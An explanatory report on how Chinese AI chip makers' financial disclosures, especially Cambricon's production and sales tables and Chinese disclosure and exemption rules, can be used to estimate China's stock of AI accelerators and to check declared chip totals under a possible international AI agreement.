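# What Chinese AI chip makers' disclosures reveal about China's stock of AI accelerators

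## How a sales record can show how many chips a country holds

AI accelerators are chips built to train and run artificial-intelligence models in data centres. The American company Nvidia dominates the world market, but China has its own makers, including Huawei, Cambricon and Hygon, and their sales have grown quickly since 2024. No public register records how many accelerators China holds. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, knew of no central tracking of existing AI chips anywhere, only public estimates that are often very uncertain.

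A company listed on a stock exchange has to publish audited accounts. An analyst can use the revenue in them, or sometimes a table of units sold, to work out roughly how many chips the company sold in a year. The analyst can then estimate the stock by adding up several years of sales and correcting the total, which is the hardest part.

### Wafers, dies, chips and servers

Chip production starts with a wafer, a thin disc of silicon. A foundry, which manufactures chips to other companies' designs, prints many copies of a circuit on the wafer and cuts it into pieces called dies. The yield is the share of dies that work, and it falls as dies get larger because a larger die is more likely to have a defect. A packaging plant then mounts one or more working dies in a single package, usually with stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) beside them. That package is the accelerator, and "one chip" below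 means one package, however many dies it contains. Accelerators sit on circuit boards, or cards, which Chinese firms often use as their unit of sale. A card can carry more than one accelerator, and a server commonly holds eight.

The count for Huawei's Ascend 910C varies widely with the unit used. Each 910C has two logic dies of about 665 square millimetres, according to the research group Epoch AI, and Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 system links 384 of the chips across 16 racks. The same machine can therefore be counted as 768 dies, 384 accelerators or one system. An analyst who starts from foundry output must also convert wafers into working dies. A standard 300-millimetre wafer has room for roughly 80 dies of that size, so if half of them worked (a figure for illustration only), the wafer would yield 40 good dies, enough for 20 accelerators.

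People sometimes confuse dies with packages. In late 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the company had shipped six million Blackwell GPUs. Epoch AI points out that he was counting dies, and that the number of packages was three million. Comparing the larger figure with a count of Chinese packages would make Nvidia's lead look twice as large as it is.

A chip count also doesn't reflect how powerful each chip is, so analysts often convert it into H100-equivalents. They divide a chip's peak computing rate by that of the H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022, and multiply by the number of chips. Huawei's Ascend 950DT is equivalent to about half an H100, and Cambricon's Siyuan 590 to about a quarter. These ratios are based on rated performance and don't account for memory or for software, where Epoch AI thinks Huawei is well behind Nvidia.

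### The companies and what they publish

Cambricon, a Beijing chip designer, has been listed in Shanghai since 2020. It earns nearly all its revenue from accelerators and the servers that contain them, and its annual report gives figures in units as well as money. Hygon, also listed in Shanghai, sells accelerators under the name DCU, but its accounts are harder to use because it also has a large business in ordinary processors. Moore Threads and MetaX listed there in December 2025, and their prospectuses and first annual reports cover a few years of much smaller sales.

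Huawei is the largest Chinese maker, but its disclosures are the least useful for estimating how many chips it has sold. Its shares are not listed, and the annual report it publishes voluntarily gives no sales figure for its Ascend accelerators. Epoch AI therefore bases its Huawei numbers on outside analysts' estimates.

All of these companies are fabless, meaning they design chips and pay a foundry to make them. Cambricon and Huawei now mainly use SMIC, China's largest foundry, which is listed in Hong Kong and Shanghai and reports its revenue and production capacity. That capacity limits how many dies SMIC can make, but not how many accelerators China can assemble, because accelerators can also use dies made elsewhere. A teardown of the 910C found dies from the Taiwanese foundry TSMC, and Huawei had stockpiled more of them.

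### From sales to a stock

A national stock is a quantity at a date, whereas sales are a flow over a period. An accounting identity connects the two:

closing stock = opening stock + domestic sales + makers' own use + imports − exports − retirements

| Term | What it counts | What a Chinese vendor's accounts offer |
|---|---|---|
| Opening stock | Accelerators in the country when the period begins | Nothing directly; an analyst adds up earlier years |
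| Domestic sales | Chips that Chinese makers sell to buyers in China | Revenue, and in some cases units |
| Makers' own use | Chips that a maker installs in its own data centres | Very little |
| Imports | Foreign accelerators that enter the country, legally or not | Nothing |
| Exports | Chips that leave after entering the count | Nothing on resale; a regional split of revenue helps keep direct foreign sales out of the domestic term |
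| Retirements | Chips that fail or that owners scrap | Nothing |

So a vendor's accounts give a good figure for one term and a little information about two others. They show almost nothing about own use because group accounts cancel out transactions between parts of the same company. When Huawei's chip business supplies Huawei's cloud business, for example, there is no outside sale. A strict count would also include unsold chips in a maker's warehouse, since they are in the country too. Chinese annual reports list these in the production and sales table, which gives the units made, sold and left in inventory. A TSMC die that Huawei packages in China belongs under domestic sales or own use, and entering it under imports as well would count it twice.

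Nobody publishes an opening stock, so analysts usually start counting from a time when it was close to zero and assume a working life for each chip. The stock is then roughly the sum of net additions over the last few years. Epoch AI considers a life of three to six years likely and counts Nvidia's chips only from 2022. While the market is growing fast, a wrong guess about what happened to older chips changes the estimate little. If sales triple every year, for example, the latest two years make up almost nine-tenths of everything ever sold. Retirements will matter much more once growth slows.

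Where a company reports revenue but not units, the analyst divides revenue by an average selling price. The price must be for the same product that earned the revenue. In one cost breakdown that Epoch AI cites, a complete server with eight H100s costs about 38 per cent more than the eight chips alone. Dividing the revenue from that server by the price of a bare chip would give about eleven chips instead of eight. This error is easy to make with vendors that sell both chips and servers, such as Cambricon.

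Nvidia offers a test of the method. Epoch AI's model, which starts from Nvidia's quarterly revenue and estimated prices, gives 2.54 million Blackwell chips through October 2025, about 15 per cent below the three million implied by Huang's statement. Nvidia comments at length on its product mix every quarter, and journalists and analysts follow its prices closely, so an estimate based on revenue alone is unlikely to be more accurate for a Chinese vendor.

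### Imports and the turn to domestic chips

Pressure from both governments has greatly shifted the balance between imports and domestic sales in a few years. Before American export controls, Nvidia had about 95 per cent of the Chinese market, by Huang's estimate in an interview quoted in *Nvidia's AI chip sales in China stall* (2026). The United States introduced controls on advanced AI chips in 2022. Nvidia responded with versions for China that met the rules, but Washington then barred those too, the A800 and H800 in October 2023 and the H20 in April 2025. Chinese buyers needed other suppliers, and by the time President Trump agreed to allow sales of the stronger H200, Beijing was encouraging them to choose domestic chips. Washington began reviewing H200 licences case by case in January 2026. Feng (2026) reported in *Game-changer?* that Beijing moved towards allowing limited purchases in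 July, while still aiming for self-sufficiency. The first deliveries followed in August. On 17 November 2026, Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said without giving a reason that the company was no longer shipping the licensed chips to China and had no current plans to resume, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

The H200 episode also shows that sales to a country can be a poor guide to how many chips are in it. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed products to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026. At $22,000 to $30,000 a chip, Epoch AI's price range for that generation in 2025, this would be about 80,000 to 110,000 chips. AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026) cites two people who said that about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong in early November while Beijing withheld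 approval for large-scale imports. Several large internet companies had each obtained only about 10,000. An analyst can't work out the number of H200s on the mainland from either the revenue or the Hong Kong stockpile, and a Chinese declaration would have to specify whether it counts chips in Hong Kong.

Some of the chips that Chinese companies own or use are outside China. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reported that the US allowed each approved buyer up to 100,000 H200s, most of which had to stay outside the mainland. Companies can also rent computing power abroad, which the US Commerce Department's export-control bureau addressed in a new rule on remote access on 15 November (BIS, 2026). The national stock counts chips by location, so it excludes those owned or rented abroad.

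### Checking a declared total

Some of the interest in China's total comes from export policy, since a government that withholds chips from a rival wants to know how many the rival has anyway. A more demanding use would arise under an international agreement to limit or supervise AI computing power, because each state would have to declare its accelerators and the others would want grounds for believing the declaration. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes a scheme in which the owners of large clusters report them confidentially, and verifiers check that the reports are correct and complete. Completeness is harder to check, because inspectors can count the chips in a declared data centre but can't visit one they don't know about.

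Sales records can help show whether a count of a country's chips is complete, because they trace chips from the maker instead of relying on owners to report them. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with commentary, would have authorities obtain several years of records from chip makers (including Huawei), server builders and distributors, and compare the buyers with the owners who came forward. Foreign inspectors might see only samples of the records. The draft assumes that even a secret government project will have bought its chips through traceable channels at some point. That seems reasonable for chips bought from a commercial vendor, but less so for chips a maker keeps for its own use.

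Published accounts contain much less detail than those records. They give totals but little information about buyers. However, a foreign analyst can read them now without anyone's permission, and the companies prepared them for investors before any treaty existed.

Chip makers' accounts are better at exposing an undercount than at confirming that a declaration is complete. Suppose a state declares two million accelerators, but its makers' accounts imply three million, even after generous allowances for exports and scrapping. The state would then have to explain the missing million. If the accounts also imply two million, the declaration is consistent with them, but it may still omit chips that never appeared in those accounts. Smuggling alone could make the omission large. The same draft treaty estimates that between 100,000 and a million H100s have already been smuggled into China.

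*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023), which adapts the methods of nuclear inspectors to AI chips, considers three ways a state could cheat: factories could under-report production, owners could divert chips from a declared site, and officials could report chips as destroyed but keep them. Sales records help most against under-reported production, provided the chips were sold by a company that kept honest books. Diversion doesn't change the national total, so a sales total can't reveal it. False reports of destruction inflate the count of retired chips, which vendors' accounts don't include, but the accounts do let an analyst work out how many chips would have to have been scrapped for the declared stock to be correct.

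Even good sales data show only who bought the chips, not where they are. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) uses Epoch AI's data to report that researchers could trace 15.7 million of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide to an owning company, but had identified the facilities housing only 15 per cent of them. (These are probably units of computing power rather than chips, because the total is so close to Epoch AI's figure for cumulative sales in H100-equivalents.) Of the 4.5 million without a named owner, the data attribute 1.12 million simply to China. The company on the invoice can also be two or three sales away from the data centre where the chip ends up. According to *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026), Nvidia's chips reach customers directly, through server builders such as Dell and Lenovo, or through distributors and resellers, and following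 every chip down that chain is infeasible.

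## What Chinese rules make firms disclose and let them withhold

The China Securities Regulatory Commission (CSRC) sets the format of listed companies' annual reports, and the stock exchanges add their own listing rules. Cambricon, Hygon, Moore Threads and MetaX all trade on the STAR Market, the Shanghai exchange's board for technology companies. How much outsiders can learn about the four companies' chip sales depends largely on two CSRC documents, the annual report format (Format Standard No. 2) and a 2025 rule on what companies may leave out.

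### What an annual report must contain

Listed companies must publish their annual reports by the end of April. They must give revenue, cost and gross margin for every product, region and sales channel that brings in more than a tenth of revenue or profit. A company that earns more from goods than from services must also include a table of production and sales, and explain any figure in it that changed by more than 30 per cent in a year. STAR Market companies must also give details of their core technology and research projects.

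Companies define their own product categories, which are often too broad for counting chips. Cambricon's *2025 Annual Report*, for example, combines chips, cards and complete servers in a single "cloud" line.

The rules on customers are looser. A company must give its combined sales to its five largest customers and their share of the total, but the rules only encourage it to name them. Cambricon's five largest customers bought 5.76 billion yuan of goods in 2025, or 88.66 per cent of its sales, and the company ticked "not applicable" beside the table that would have named them. But four of the five were new, and another item on the form covers new customers, so Cambricon gave the amount each of those four had bought. Subtracting those amounts from the total leaves 1.24 billion yuan for the fifth customer, which Cambricon describes only as a long-term partner. The rules treat suppliers the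 same way, and Cambricon did not name the one that accounted for 55.34 per cent of its purchases.

| Item | What the company must give | Does the audit opinion cover it? | What may be missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total revenue | One figure for the whole group | Yes | Nothing |
| Breakdown by product, region and channel | Revenue, cost and margin | No, where it appears in the management discussion | Detail within broad categories |
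| Production and sales table | Units made, sold and in stock | No | Detail on individual models |
| Five largest customers | Combined sales and share of total | No | Names |
| Five largest suppliers | Combined purchases and share of total | No | Names |
| Quarterly results | Revenue and profit | No | Most of the annual detail |

### What auditors check

China's Securities Law requires companies to have their annual accounts audited. They can publish quarterly reports without an audit, and usually publish half-year reports without one too. The annual audit later determines the total that the four quarters must add up to, but an analyst who reacts to a jump in a single quarter is relying on management's unaudited figures.

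Even in an annual report, the audit opinion does not usually cover the production and sales tables. Zhongxingcai Guanghua's *Audit Report* (2025) on Nationz, another Chinese chip designer, for example, covers only the balance sheet, the statements of income, cash flow and shareholders' equity, and the notes to them. The production and sales tables are in the management discussion. Auditing standards require the auditor to read that section and point out anything that clearly conflicts with the accounts, which is a much weaker check than testing the unit figures themselves.

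Auditors examine revenue more closely. Huaxing (2026), auditing Furi Electronics, treated it as a key audit matter because the amount was large and management's performance depended on it. Baker Tilly China audits Intellifusion, a Shenzhen AI company that rents out computing power. In its *Reply to the Inquiry Letter on Intellifusion's 2025 Annual Report* (2026), it reported writing to customers who accounted for 98.55 per cent of the company's computing revenue, all of whom replied. Its staff also counted the servers in the data centre. So at least one Chinese owner of AI hardware has had a physical count by an outside auditor with legal liability, although the auditor didn't publish the result.

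A clean audit opinion is weak evidence on its own that a company's accounts are correct, because most companies receive one. According to the CSRC's *Accounting Supervision Report on 2025 Annual Financial Statements* (2026), 5,303 of the 5,517 companies that filed on time did. The regulator still found mistakes when it sampled the accounts. Some companies had booked the full value of goods (the gross method) when they were only acting as agents and should have recorded only their margin (the net method). The choice of method affects any chip estimate based on revenue.

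### The 2025 rule on withholding

The CSRC brought together exemptions that had been scattered across several sets of rules in the *Provisions on the Deferral and Exemption of Information Disclosure by Listed Companies* (Announcement No. 8 of 2025). It issued the Provisions on 7 April 2025, and they took effect on 1 July alongside the general disclosure rules in the *Administrative Measures for Information Disclosure by Listed Companies* (2025).

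The provisions let a company withhold state secrets and other information whose release could break state secrecy rules. It may also withhold commercial secrets, including its customers' and suppliers' business information, if publication could seriously harm the company, its customers or its suppliers. The CSRC explained that a company can delay an announcement, skip it, or publish a report with code names, summaries or gaps in place of the sensitive details. None of these methods permits a false number, so the amount listed beside "Customer A" must still be true.

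Companies must record what they withhold in a register and keep those records for at least ten years. The register lists the type of document, the type of information (the rule gives customer and supplier names as an example) and the internal approval. For a commercial secret, the company must also record its reasons, the likely effects of publication and who knows the information. Within ten days of publishing a periodic report, it must send these records to the exchange and the CSRC's local office. Chinese regulators therefore know what kinds of facts a chip maker has withheld and why, but the customer and supplier names themselves may be only in the company's contracts.

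Cambricon's annual report discloses far less. The company says it withheld information that could hurt its business or harm the company and related parties. It cites the STAR Market listing rules and its own internal policy but doesn't list the withheld items. The wording suggests commercial secrecy, but the form uses one heading for both commercial and state secrets, so an outsider can't rule out state secrets.

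### The exception for state-owned customers

When a company identifies its five largest customers, it must count buyers under the same controller as one customer. Cambricon's report repeats the standard exception, which keeps buyers separate if their only common controller is a state-asset management agency. The best-known such agency, the State-owned Assets Supervision and Administration Commission, oversees dozens of large central enterprises, including the three big telecoms operators. Provincial branches of one operator would still count as one customer because the operator controls them.

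Suppose a chip designer sells 10 billion yuan of accelerators. Five private internet companies buy 1.2, 1.1, 1.0, 0.9 and 0.8 billion yuan of them, eight enterprises under one state-asset agency buy 0.5 billion each, and small customers buy the remaining billion. If the designer uses the exception to count the eight enterprises separately, its five largest customers are all private and make up 50 per cent of sales. Without the exception, the state group would be the largest customer, at 4 billion, and the top five would make up 82 per cent. A reader of the published figure could easily conclude that state demand was minor when it was 40 per cent of sales.

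The exception makes business sense because the agency owns shares in its enterprises but doesn't normally do their purchasing, and combining their purchases would make many unrelated companies look like one dominant buyer. But the exception also removes the most useful subtotal for readers who want to know how many chips the Chinese state controls.

In Cambricon's case, the exception matters less than the lack of customer names. Customers outside the top five accounted for only 11.34 per cent of sales in 2025, or 737 million yuan, so state buyers among them bought at most that much. But any or all of the top five could be state-owned, so from this table alone, the state's share of sales could be anywhere from almost none to nearly all.

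### What inquiry letters bring out

Exchanges read annual reports and send companies written questions. The companies publish their replies, often with opinions from the auditor and the investment bank that sponsored the share issue. These replies contain some of the best evidence on Chinese chip sales, partly because exchanges can ask for details that the annual report format leaves out.

In 2022 the Shanghai exchange questioned Cambricon about its 2021 results. More than 60 per cent of its 2021 revenue had come from computing clusters, mostly from one project for the city of Kunshan. Cambricon's *Reply to the Inquiry Letter on Its 2021 Annual Report* (2022) says the buyer accepted the equipment on 16 December 2021, three days after the contract signing date given in an earlier announcement. Cambricon then booked 450 million yuan. About 293 million of this came from its own chips and cards,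 and the rest came from accessories, software and other companies' equipment. An analyst who divided the full 450 million by the price of a card would have overestimated the number of cards by about 54 per cent.

Cambricon had used the gross method for this project, and its auditor agreed. Intellifusion used the net method for servers it bought for 46 million yuan in 2024 and resold unused at a higher price. It recorded only its margin as revenue, so the revenue figure leaves out most of what the servers sold for.

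The exchange also asked Cambricon to name its second- to fifth-largest customers. Cambricon answered with descriptions such as "a certain server maker" but gave their purchases to the nearest 100 yuan. Later that year it applied to sell new shares, and the exchange asked for the largest customers in each product line. In its December reply, Cambricon (2022) names Inspur, a large server maker, as the buyer of 31.07 million yuan of cloud products in 2021, exactly the amount that the May reply gives for the unnamed server maker. The May reply names Beijing Kuanrui Technology, with purchases of 8.34 million yuan, and the December reply gives the same figure for a "Company L", so comparing the two replies is enough to identify both masked customers.

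Another question concerned unit sales and prices for Cambricon's edge chips, small processors used outside data centres. Cambricon gave neither figure, replying instead that shipments had grown more than tenfold and the average price had fallen by 42.41 per cent. Revenue from these chips had risen to 8.41 times its 2020 level, so unit sales must have risen to about 14.6 times their 2020 level (8.41 ÷ 0.576). The company had said elsewhere that it sold nearly a million of its main edge chip in 2021, which implies roughly 68,000 in 2020. Edge chips don't belong in a count of accelerators, but the same arithmetic works for any product if the company discloses the changes in revenue and average price and one year's sales volume.

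In 2026 the exchange asked Intellifusion about its rented computing power, including the end users and the model and number of its GPUs. Intellifusion's *Reply to the Inquiry Letter on Its 2025 Annual Report* (2026) withholds the model and number as commercially sensitive. It uses letters in place of names for equipment suppliers (A to E) and for five public-sector customers of another Intellifusion business. The company names its main direct customer, Beijing Deyuan Fanghui, but describes the end user only as "Company Z" and its clients.

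However, the reply gives enough other figures to work out the missing one. Intellifusion charges for 4,000 units of computing power, with an average of eight to a server, and puts the cluster's total capacity at 3,956 petaflops in the FP16 number format. Dividing the capacity by the number of units gives 989 teraflops per unit, which is Nvidia's rating for the H100. The cluster almost certainly contains 4,000 chips of that generation, but the calculation can't show which model because the H800 and H200 have the same rating. It also doesn't point to smuggling, since Intellifusion acquired the equipment from suppliers in China in 2023 and 2024, and Nvidia could legally sell the H800 there until October 2023.

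This example fills a small part of the gap that vendors' accounts leave on imports. A listed company that buys foreign accelerators has to record them as assets, and an exchange can ask what they are. This method works only for listed owners that the exchange chooses to question.

### Hong Kong and the United States

Companies listed in Hong Kong have no general duty to name their customers. The listing rules, compiled in HKEX's *Guide to Preparing Annual Reports* (2024), require them to disclose the percentage of revenue from their largest customer and from their five largest combined. They must also disclose whether directors or major shareholders have an interest in those customers. If the five largest account for less than 30 per cent of revenue, the company can state only that.

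American accounting standards make a company disclose how much revenue came from each customer that contributed 10 per cent or more of the total, but not the customer's identity. A separate Securities and Exchange Commission rule used to require companies to name customers on whom a business heavily depended. In 2020 the Commission replaced it with a more general duty to describe such dependence. Nvidia now labels its largest direct customers with letters, much as Cambricon did in its December 2022 reply.

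The rules differ most on state customers. American standards treat a national government as a single customer. The international standards that many Hong Kong companies follow let the company judge whether a government and the businesses it controls should count as one customer, based partly on how closely they are integrated. Under the mainland's exception, enterprises whose only link is a shared state-asset agency count as separate customers, and the company doesn't have to make that judgement.

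Auditors do a limited review of American quarterly accounts, which makes them somewhat more reliable than Chinese ones. But for counting chips, the main advantage of mainland disclosure is the production and sales table, which neither Hong Kong nor the United States requires as a general rule.

### The cost of false figures

Under Article 197 of the Securities Law, a company that publishes false or misleading information, or leaves out something important, faces a fine of 1 million to 10 million yuan. Responsible managers can each be fined 500,000 to 5 million yuan. The 2025 provisions apply the same article to companies that misuse an exemption. These fines are small for a company of Cambricon's size, since 10 million yuan is about 0.15 per cent of its 2025 revenue.

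The other consequences are more serious. Lying in the documents for a share issue can cost a company between 10 and 100 per cent of the money it raised. For a placement like Cambricon's in 2025, which raised 3.985 billion yuan, that would be about 0.4 billion to 4 billion yuan. Executives can go to prison for up to ten years in the worst cases of false disclosure, investors can sue, and the exchange can delist the company.

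Zeda Yisheng, a software company on the STAR Market, faced all of these consequences except prison. In 2023 the CSRC found that it had used fake contracts and fictitious business to inflate its revenue by about 342 million yuan between 2016 and 2019, before it listed, and had kept inflating it in later annual reports. The regulator fined the company 86 million yuan, the exchange delisted it, and more than 7,000 investors received about 280 million yuan in a settlement. A year before the CSRC's finding, Cambricon had listed Zeda Yisheng among the companies whose accounting for system sales resembled its own. There is no suggestion that Cambricon's sales were false, but the case shows that a comparison with industry peers in an inquiry reply is weak evidence.

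These penalties mainly deter exaggeration, because companies usually lie to look more successful. Invented sales would make an analyst's chip count too high. A state hiding part of its country's stock would want firms to leave sales out of their accounts, and the penalties are a much less convincing deterrent to that. The law also punishes omissions, but the state would have to enforce it against omissions it wanted.

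### Protection from sanctions or a defect in the evidence

Chinese chip companies have good reasons not to name their business partners. Cambricon and some of its subsidiaries are on the Entity List, the American trade blacklist, and its annual report lists this as a supply-chain risk. If Cambricon named the supplier behind 55 per cent of its purchases, American officials could target that supplier next. Customers are also at risk, because the US Commerce Department warned in May 2025 that using certain Chinese accelerators, including several of Huawei's, could violate American export rules. From the company's side, a code name is a reasonable precaution, and the CSRC accepts harm to other businesses as a ground for using one.

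The CSRC has also acknowledged that some companies are suspected of abusing exemptions to avoid disclosure. When a company withholds a customer's name, outsiders can't tell whether the customer fears sanctions or the company would find the name embarrassing. Sales to the military or to sensitive government bodies are the most likely to qualify as state secrets, so companies are most likely to omit the sales that a foreign government would most want to trace.

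Missing customer names have little effect on an estimate of how many chips a company sold, but they make it much harder to establish who has the chips or to match a maker's sales against the hardware that owners report under a treaty. A treaty could address this without changing public disclosure by letting inspectors see, in confidence, the registers of withheld information and then the contracts behind the entries. The names would stay out of public view, but China would have to trust the inspectors not to pass them to the officials who draw up sanctions.

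## Cambricon: from annual report to number of chips

Cambricon's accelerators are the easiest to count of any Chinese maker's, because the company reports unit sales and earns little from other products. But its annual report doesn't give the number of accelerators sold, because the unit figures also include much cheaper chips. An analyst has to separate the two and then work out whether one unit is always one chip.

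### The production and sales table

The table in Cambricon's 2025 report has a single row, "AI chips and boards", counted in pieces. Cambricon's *2024 Annual Report* has the same row and also gives percentage changes from 2023, which an analyst can use to calculate approximate 2023 figures.

| Pieces | 2023 (derived) | 2024 | 2025 | Change in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Made | about 225,600 | 25,042 | 127,673 | +409.84% |
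| Sold | about 25,800 | 38,941 | 117,436 | +201.57% |
| In stock at year-end | about 871,000 | 851,666 | 857,057 | +0.63% |

Two of Cambricon's figures look odd. In 2024 it sold 13,899 more pieces than it made, and at the end of 2025 it had enough stock for about seven years of sales.

Nearly all of Cambricon's 2025 revenue, 6.477 billion yuan, came from its cloud line of data-centre products. Its edge line brought in 3.39 million yuan, licensing and software 2.29 million, and other items 14.66 million. Foreign sales were 67,082 yuan, roughly the price of one accelerator, so Cambricon directly exported almost no chips.

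The 117,436 pieces therefore include two very different products, accelerators and edge chips, and the accelerators earned almost all the revenue. If every piece had been an accelerator, the average price would have been about 55,150 yuan. To estimate the accelerator price more accurately, an analyst needs to know how many of the pieces were edge chips.

### Epoch AI's calculation

Epoch AI's *Methodology* uses the 2024 figures to estimate the price of an edge chip, then applies that price to 2025:

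1. Cambricon's output grew by 409.84 per cent in 2025, so its 2024 output was 127,673 ÷ 5.0984, or about 25,042 pieces.
2. Its sales grew by 201.57 per cent, so 2024 sales were 117,436 ÷ 3.0157, or about 38,943 pieces.
3. Epoch AI assumes that everything Cambricon made in 2024 was a Siyuan 590, its main accelerator, and that it sold them all that year. The other 13,901 pieces sold must then have been edge chips.
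4. Edge revenue in 2024 was 6.54 million yuan, which works out at about 471 yuan a chip.
5. At the same price, the 3.39 million yuan of edge revenue in 2025 represents about 7,204 chips.
6. That leaves 110,232 Siyuan 590s sold in 2025. Dividing cloud revenue by this number gives about 58,760 yuan each.

Cambricon's own table for 2024 confirms the first two steps. It lists 25,042 pieces made and 38,941 sold, and the difference of two pieces comes from rounding in the growth rate.

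Separating out the edge chips makes a big difference for 2024. On these figures, they brought in about half a per cent of revenue but made up more than a third of the pieces sold. Counting all 38,941 pieces as accelerators would overestimate the number of accelerators by about 55 per cent. For 2025, the same mistake would add only 6.5 per cent, because accelerator sales had grown so much.

In its accounts, Cambricon lists cards based on the Siyuan 100, 270, 290 and 370, but not the 590. Epoch AI relies partly on an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that all of Cambricon's 2024 revenue came from the 590. If some of the chips were older models, the number of accelerators would be the same, but their combined computing power would be lower.

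Epoch AI divides Cambricon's annual chip total among the quarters in proportion to revenue to estimate how many chips it had sold by a date within the year. For 2025 this gives about 18,900, 30,000, 29,300 and 32,100 chips. The split assumes a constant price, so if the price rose during the year, the estimates are too low for the early quarters and too high for the late ones.

### The 857,057 pieces in stock

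The notes to Cambricon's accounts rule out a hidden stock of accelerators in its warehouse, even though the 857,057 pieces there seem to be several times the number of chips the company has sold since 2024. Cambricon values these finished goods at 536.1 million yuan before write-downs and 353.5 million after them, or about 626 and 412 yuan per piece. A Siyuan 590 costs far more to make. Dividing the cloud line's cost of sales by Epoch AI's figure of 110,232 chips gives about 26,300 yuan per chip. At that cost, the pieces in stock would be worth 22.5 billion yuan, more than the company's total assets of 13.4 billion.

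Cambricon already had about 871,000 of these pieces in stock at the end of 2023, before the 590 sold in large numbers. Its entire inventory at that date, including raw materials, was worth 99.4 million yuan after write-downs, or at most 114 yuan a piece. By the end of 2024 it had written off 86 per cent of the cost of its finished goods, leaving about 42 yuan a piece.

Cambricon doesn't identify the product, but the most likely explanation is unsold Siyuan 220s, the edge chip of which it sold nearly a million in 2021. The company now says it has sold just over a million since launch, so demand must have mostly disappeared after 2021. At the 2025 rate of edge sales, selling the stock would take more than a century.

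The warehouse does contain some accelerators. A 590 sells for more than twice what it costs to make, so Cambricon has no reason to write down a new one. The 353.5 million yuan of value left after write-downs must therefore include the full cost of any new 590s, which limits them to about 13,400. The warehouse may also hold some older data-centre cards. Cambricon reversed 34 million yuan of earlier write-downs on finished goods in 2025, which suggests that some old stock had become saleable again. But even if the entire value before write-downs consisted of chips that cost as much as a 590, there would be only about 20,400 of them.

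An inspector who didn't know this could wrongly add 857,057 accelerators to China's total because a company listed them as "AI chips and boards", which would make an honest declaration look false.

### The pieces that go missing

The table also allows a simple check called a roll-forward. Opening stock plus output minus sales should equal closing stock. For 2025:

851,666 + 127,673 − 117,436 = 861,903

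Cambricon reported sales of 857,057 pieces, 4,846 fewer than left its stock. The gap may be goods that the company had dispatched but not yet booked as sold. Its inventory note lists 129.9 million yuan of such goods at the end of 2025. At 26,300 yuan each, this would be about 4,900 accelerators, within 2 per cent of the gap.

The close match could still be a coincidence, because the 2024 figures have a similar gap that dispatched goods can't explain. Adding output to the opening stock of about 871,000 pieces and subtracting sales gives about 857,100, but Cambricon reported a closing stock of 851,666, about 5,400 lower. Dispatched goods at the end of 2024 were worth only 117,561 yuan, enough for about six accelerators, so something else must have removed those pieces. Cambricon may have scrapped old edge chips, given some away as samples or used some in its own laboratories, and it may have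 done the same in 2025.

If the pieces missing from 2025 were accelerators in transit, they were in China at the end of the year and belong in the national stock, although the revenue from them will appear in 2026. If they were scrapped edge chips, they don't affect the national stock. The gap is 3.8 per cent of the year's output, which is too small for a large diversion, but an inspector would need Cambricon's inventory ledger by model to find out what the missing pieces were.

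### Testing the split between accelerators and edge chips

Epoch AI assumes that Cambricon sold as many 590s as it made in 2024. This is unlikely to be exactly true, but Cambricon's inventory limits how far off it can be. At the end of 2024, finished goods were worth 36.0 million yuan after write-downs. The average accelerator cost Cambricon about 20,200 yuan that year, so at most about 1,800 new ones were left over. Cambricon started the year with 99.4 million yuan of inventory, which would amount to only about 4,900 chips even if all of it were finished 590s. If everything Cambricon made in 2024 was an accelerator, it therefore sold between about 23,300 and 30,000 of them. Epoch AI also cites outside estimates of 25,000 to 26,000.

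This uncertainty has little effect on the 2025 estimate. Selling fewer accelerators in 2024 would mean more edge chips at a lower price, and selling more accelerators would mean the opposite. Applying Epoch AI's remaining steps to both extremes gives a range of about 109,300 to 112,800 accelerators in 2025.

The other main assumption is that edge chips still sold for 471 yuan in 2025. The edge line's gross margin fell from 51.5 to 44.5 per cent, which suggests that the price fell. Unit cost is probably steadier than price, since Cambricon had a huge stock of edge chips and little reason to make more. If unit cost stayed at its 2024 level of about 228 yuan, the edge line's 2025 cost of sales of 1.88 million yuan implies about 8,250 edge chips sold at about 411 yuan each. This lowers the estimated number of accelerators by about 1 per cent.

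Another estimate uses output and the balance sheet instead of edge revenue and prices. It assumes that all 127,673 pieces made in 2025 were accelerators and that Cambricon supplied edge customers from old stock. The value of finished goods before write-downs rose by 280.9 million yuan during the year, equal to about 10,700 accelerators at cost. Dispatched goods account for about 4,900 more. Subtracting both leaves roughly 112,100 accelerators sold, within 2 per cent of Epoch AI's figure. The two estimates aren't fully independent, because the unit cost comes from Epoch AI's count, and this one would be off if the finished goods included many complete servers.

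| How the edge chips are estimated | Edge chips in 2025 | Accelerators in 2025 | Average accelerator price (yuan) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edge sales at all | 0 | 117,436 | 55,150 |
| From output and stock | 5,400 | 112,100 | 57,800 |
| Constant edge price (Epoch AI) | 7,204 | 110,232 | 58,760 |
| Constant edge unit cost | 8,250 | 109,200 | 59,300 |
| About the same number as in 2024 | 14,000 | 103,436 | 62,620 |

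The top and bottom rows are deliberately extreme. Cambricon did sell some edge chips in 2025, and it could have sold 14,000 only if the price had halved to about 242 yuan. Even these extremes are only about 6 per cent either side of the central estimate. The more plausible methods differ by less than 3 per cent, if each piece in the cloud line is one accelerator.

### The implied price

Epoch AI compares its implied price of 58,760 yuan with a market price of 60,000 to 80,000 yuan reported in September 2025, and suggests that the largest customers got volume discounts. Tax may also explain some of the difference, because revenue in company accounts excludes value-added tax, whereas quoted prices in China often include it. Adding the 13 per cent tax brings the implied price to about 66,400 yuan, which is within the reported range.

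Without the unit figures, an analyst who had only the cloud revenue and the reported market price would have estimated between 81,000 and 108,000 accelerators. That range is almost twice as wide as the one in the table above, and its upper end is below Epoch AI's estimate.

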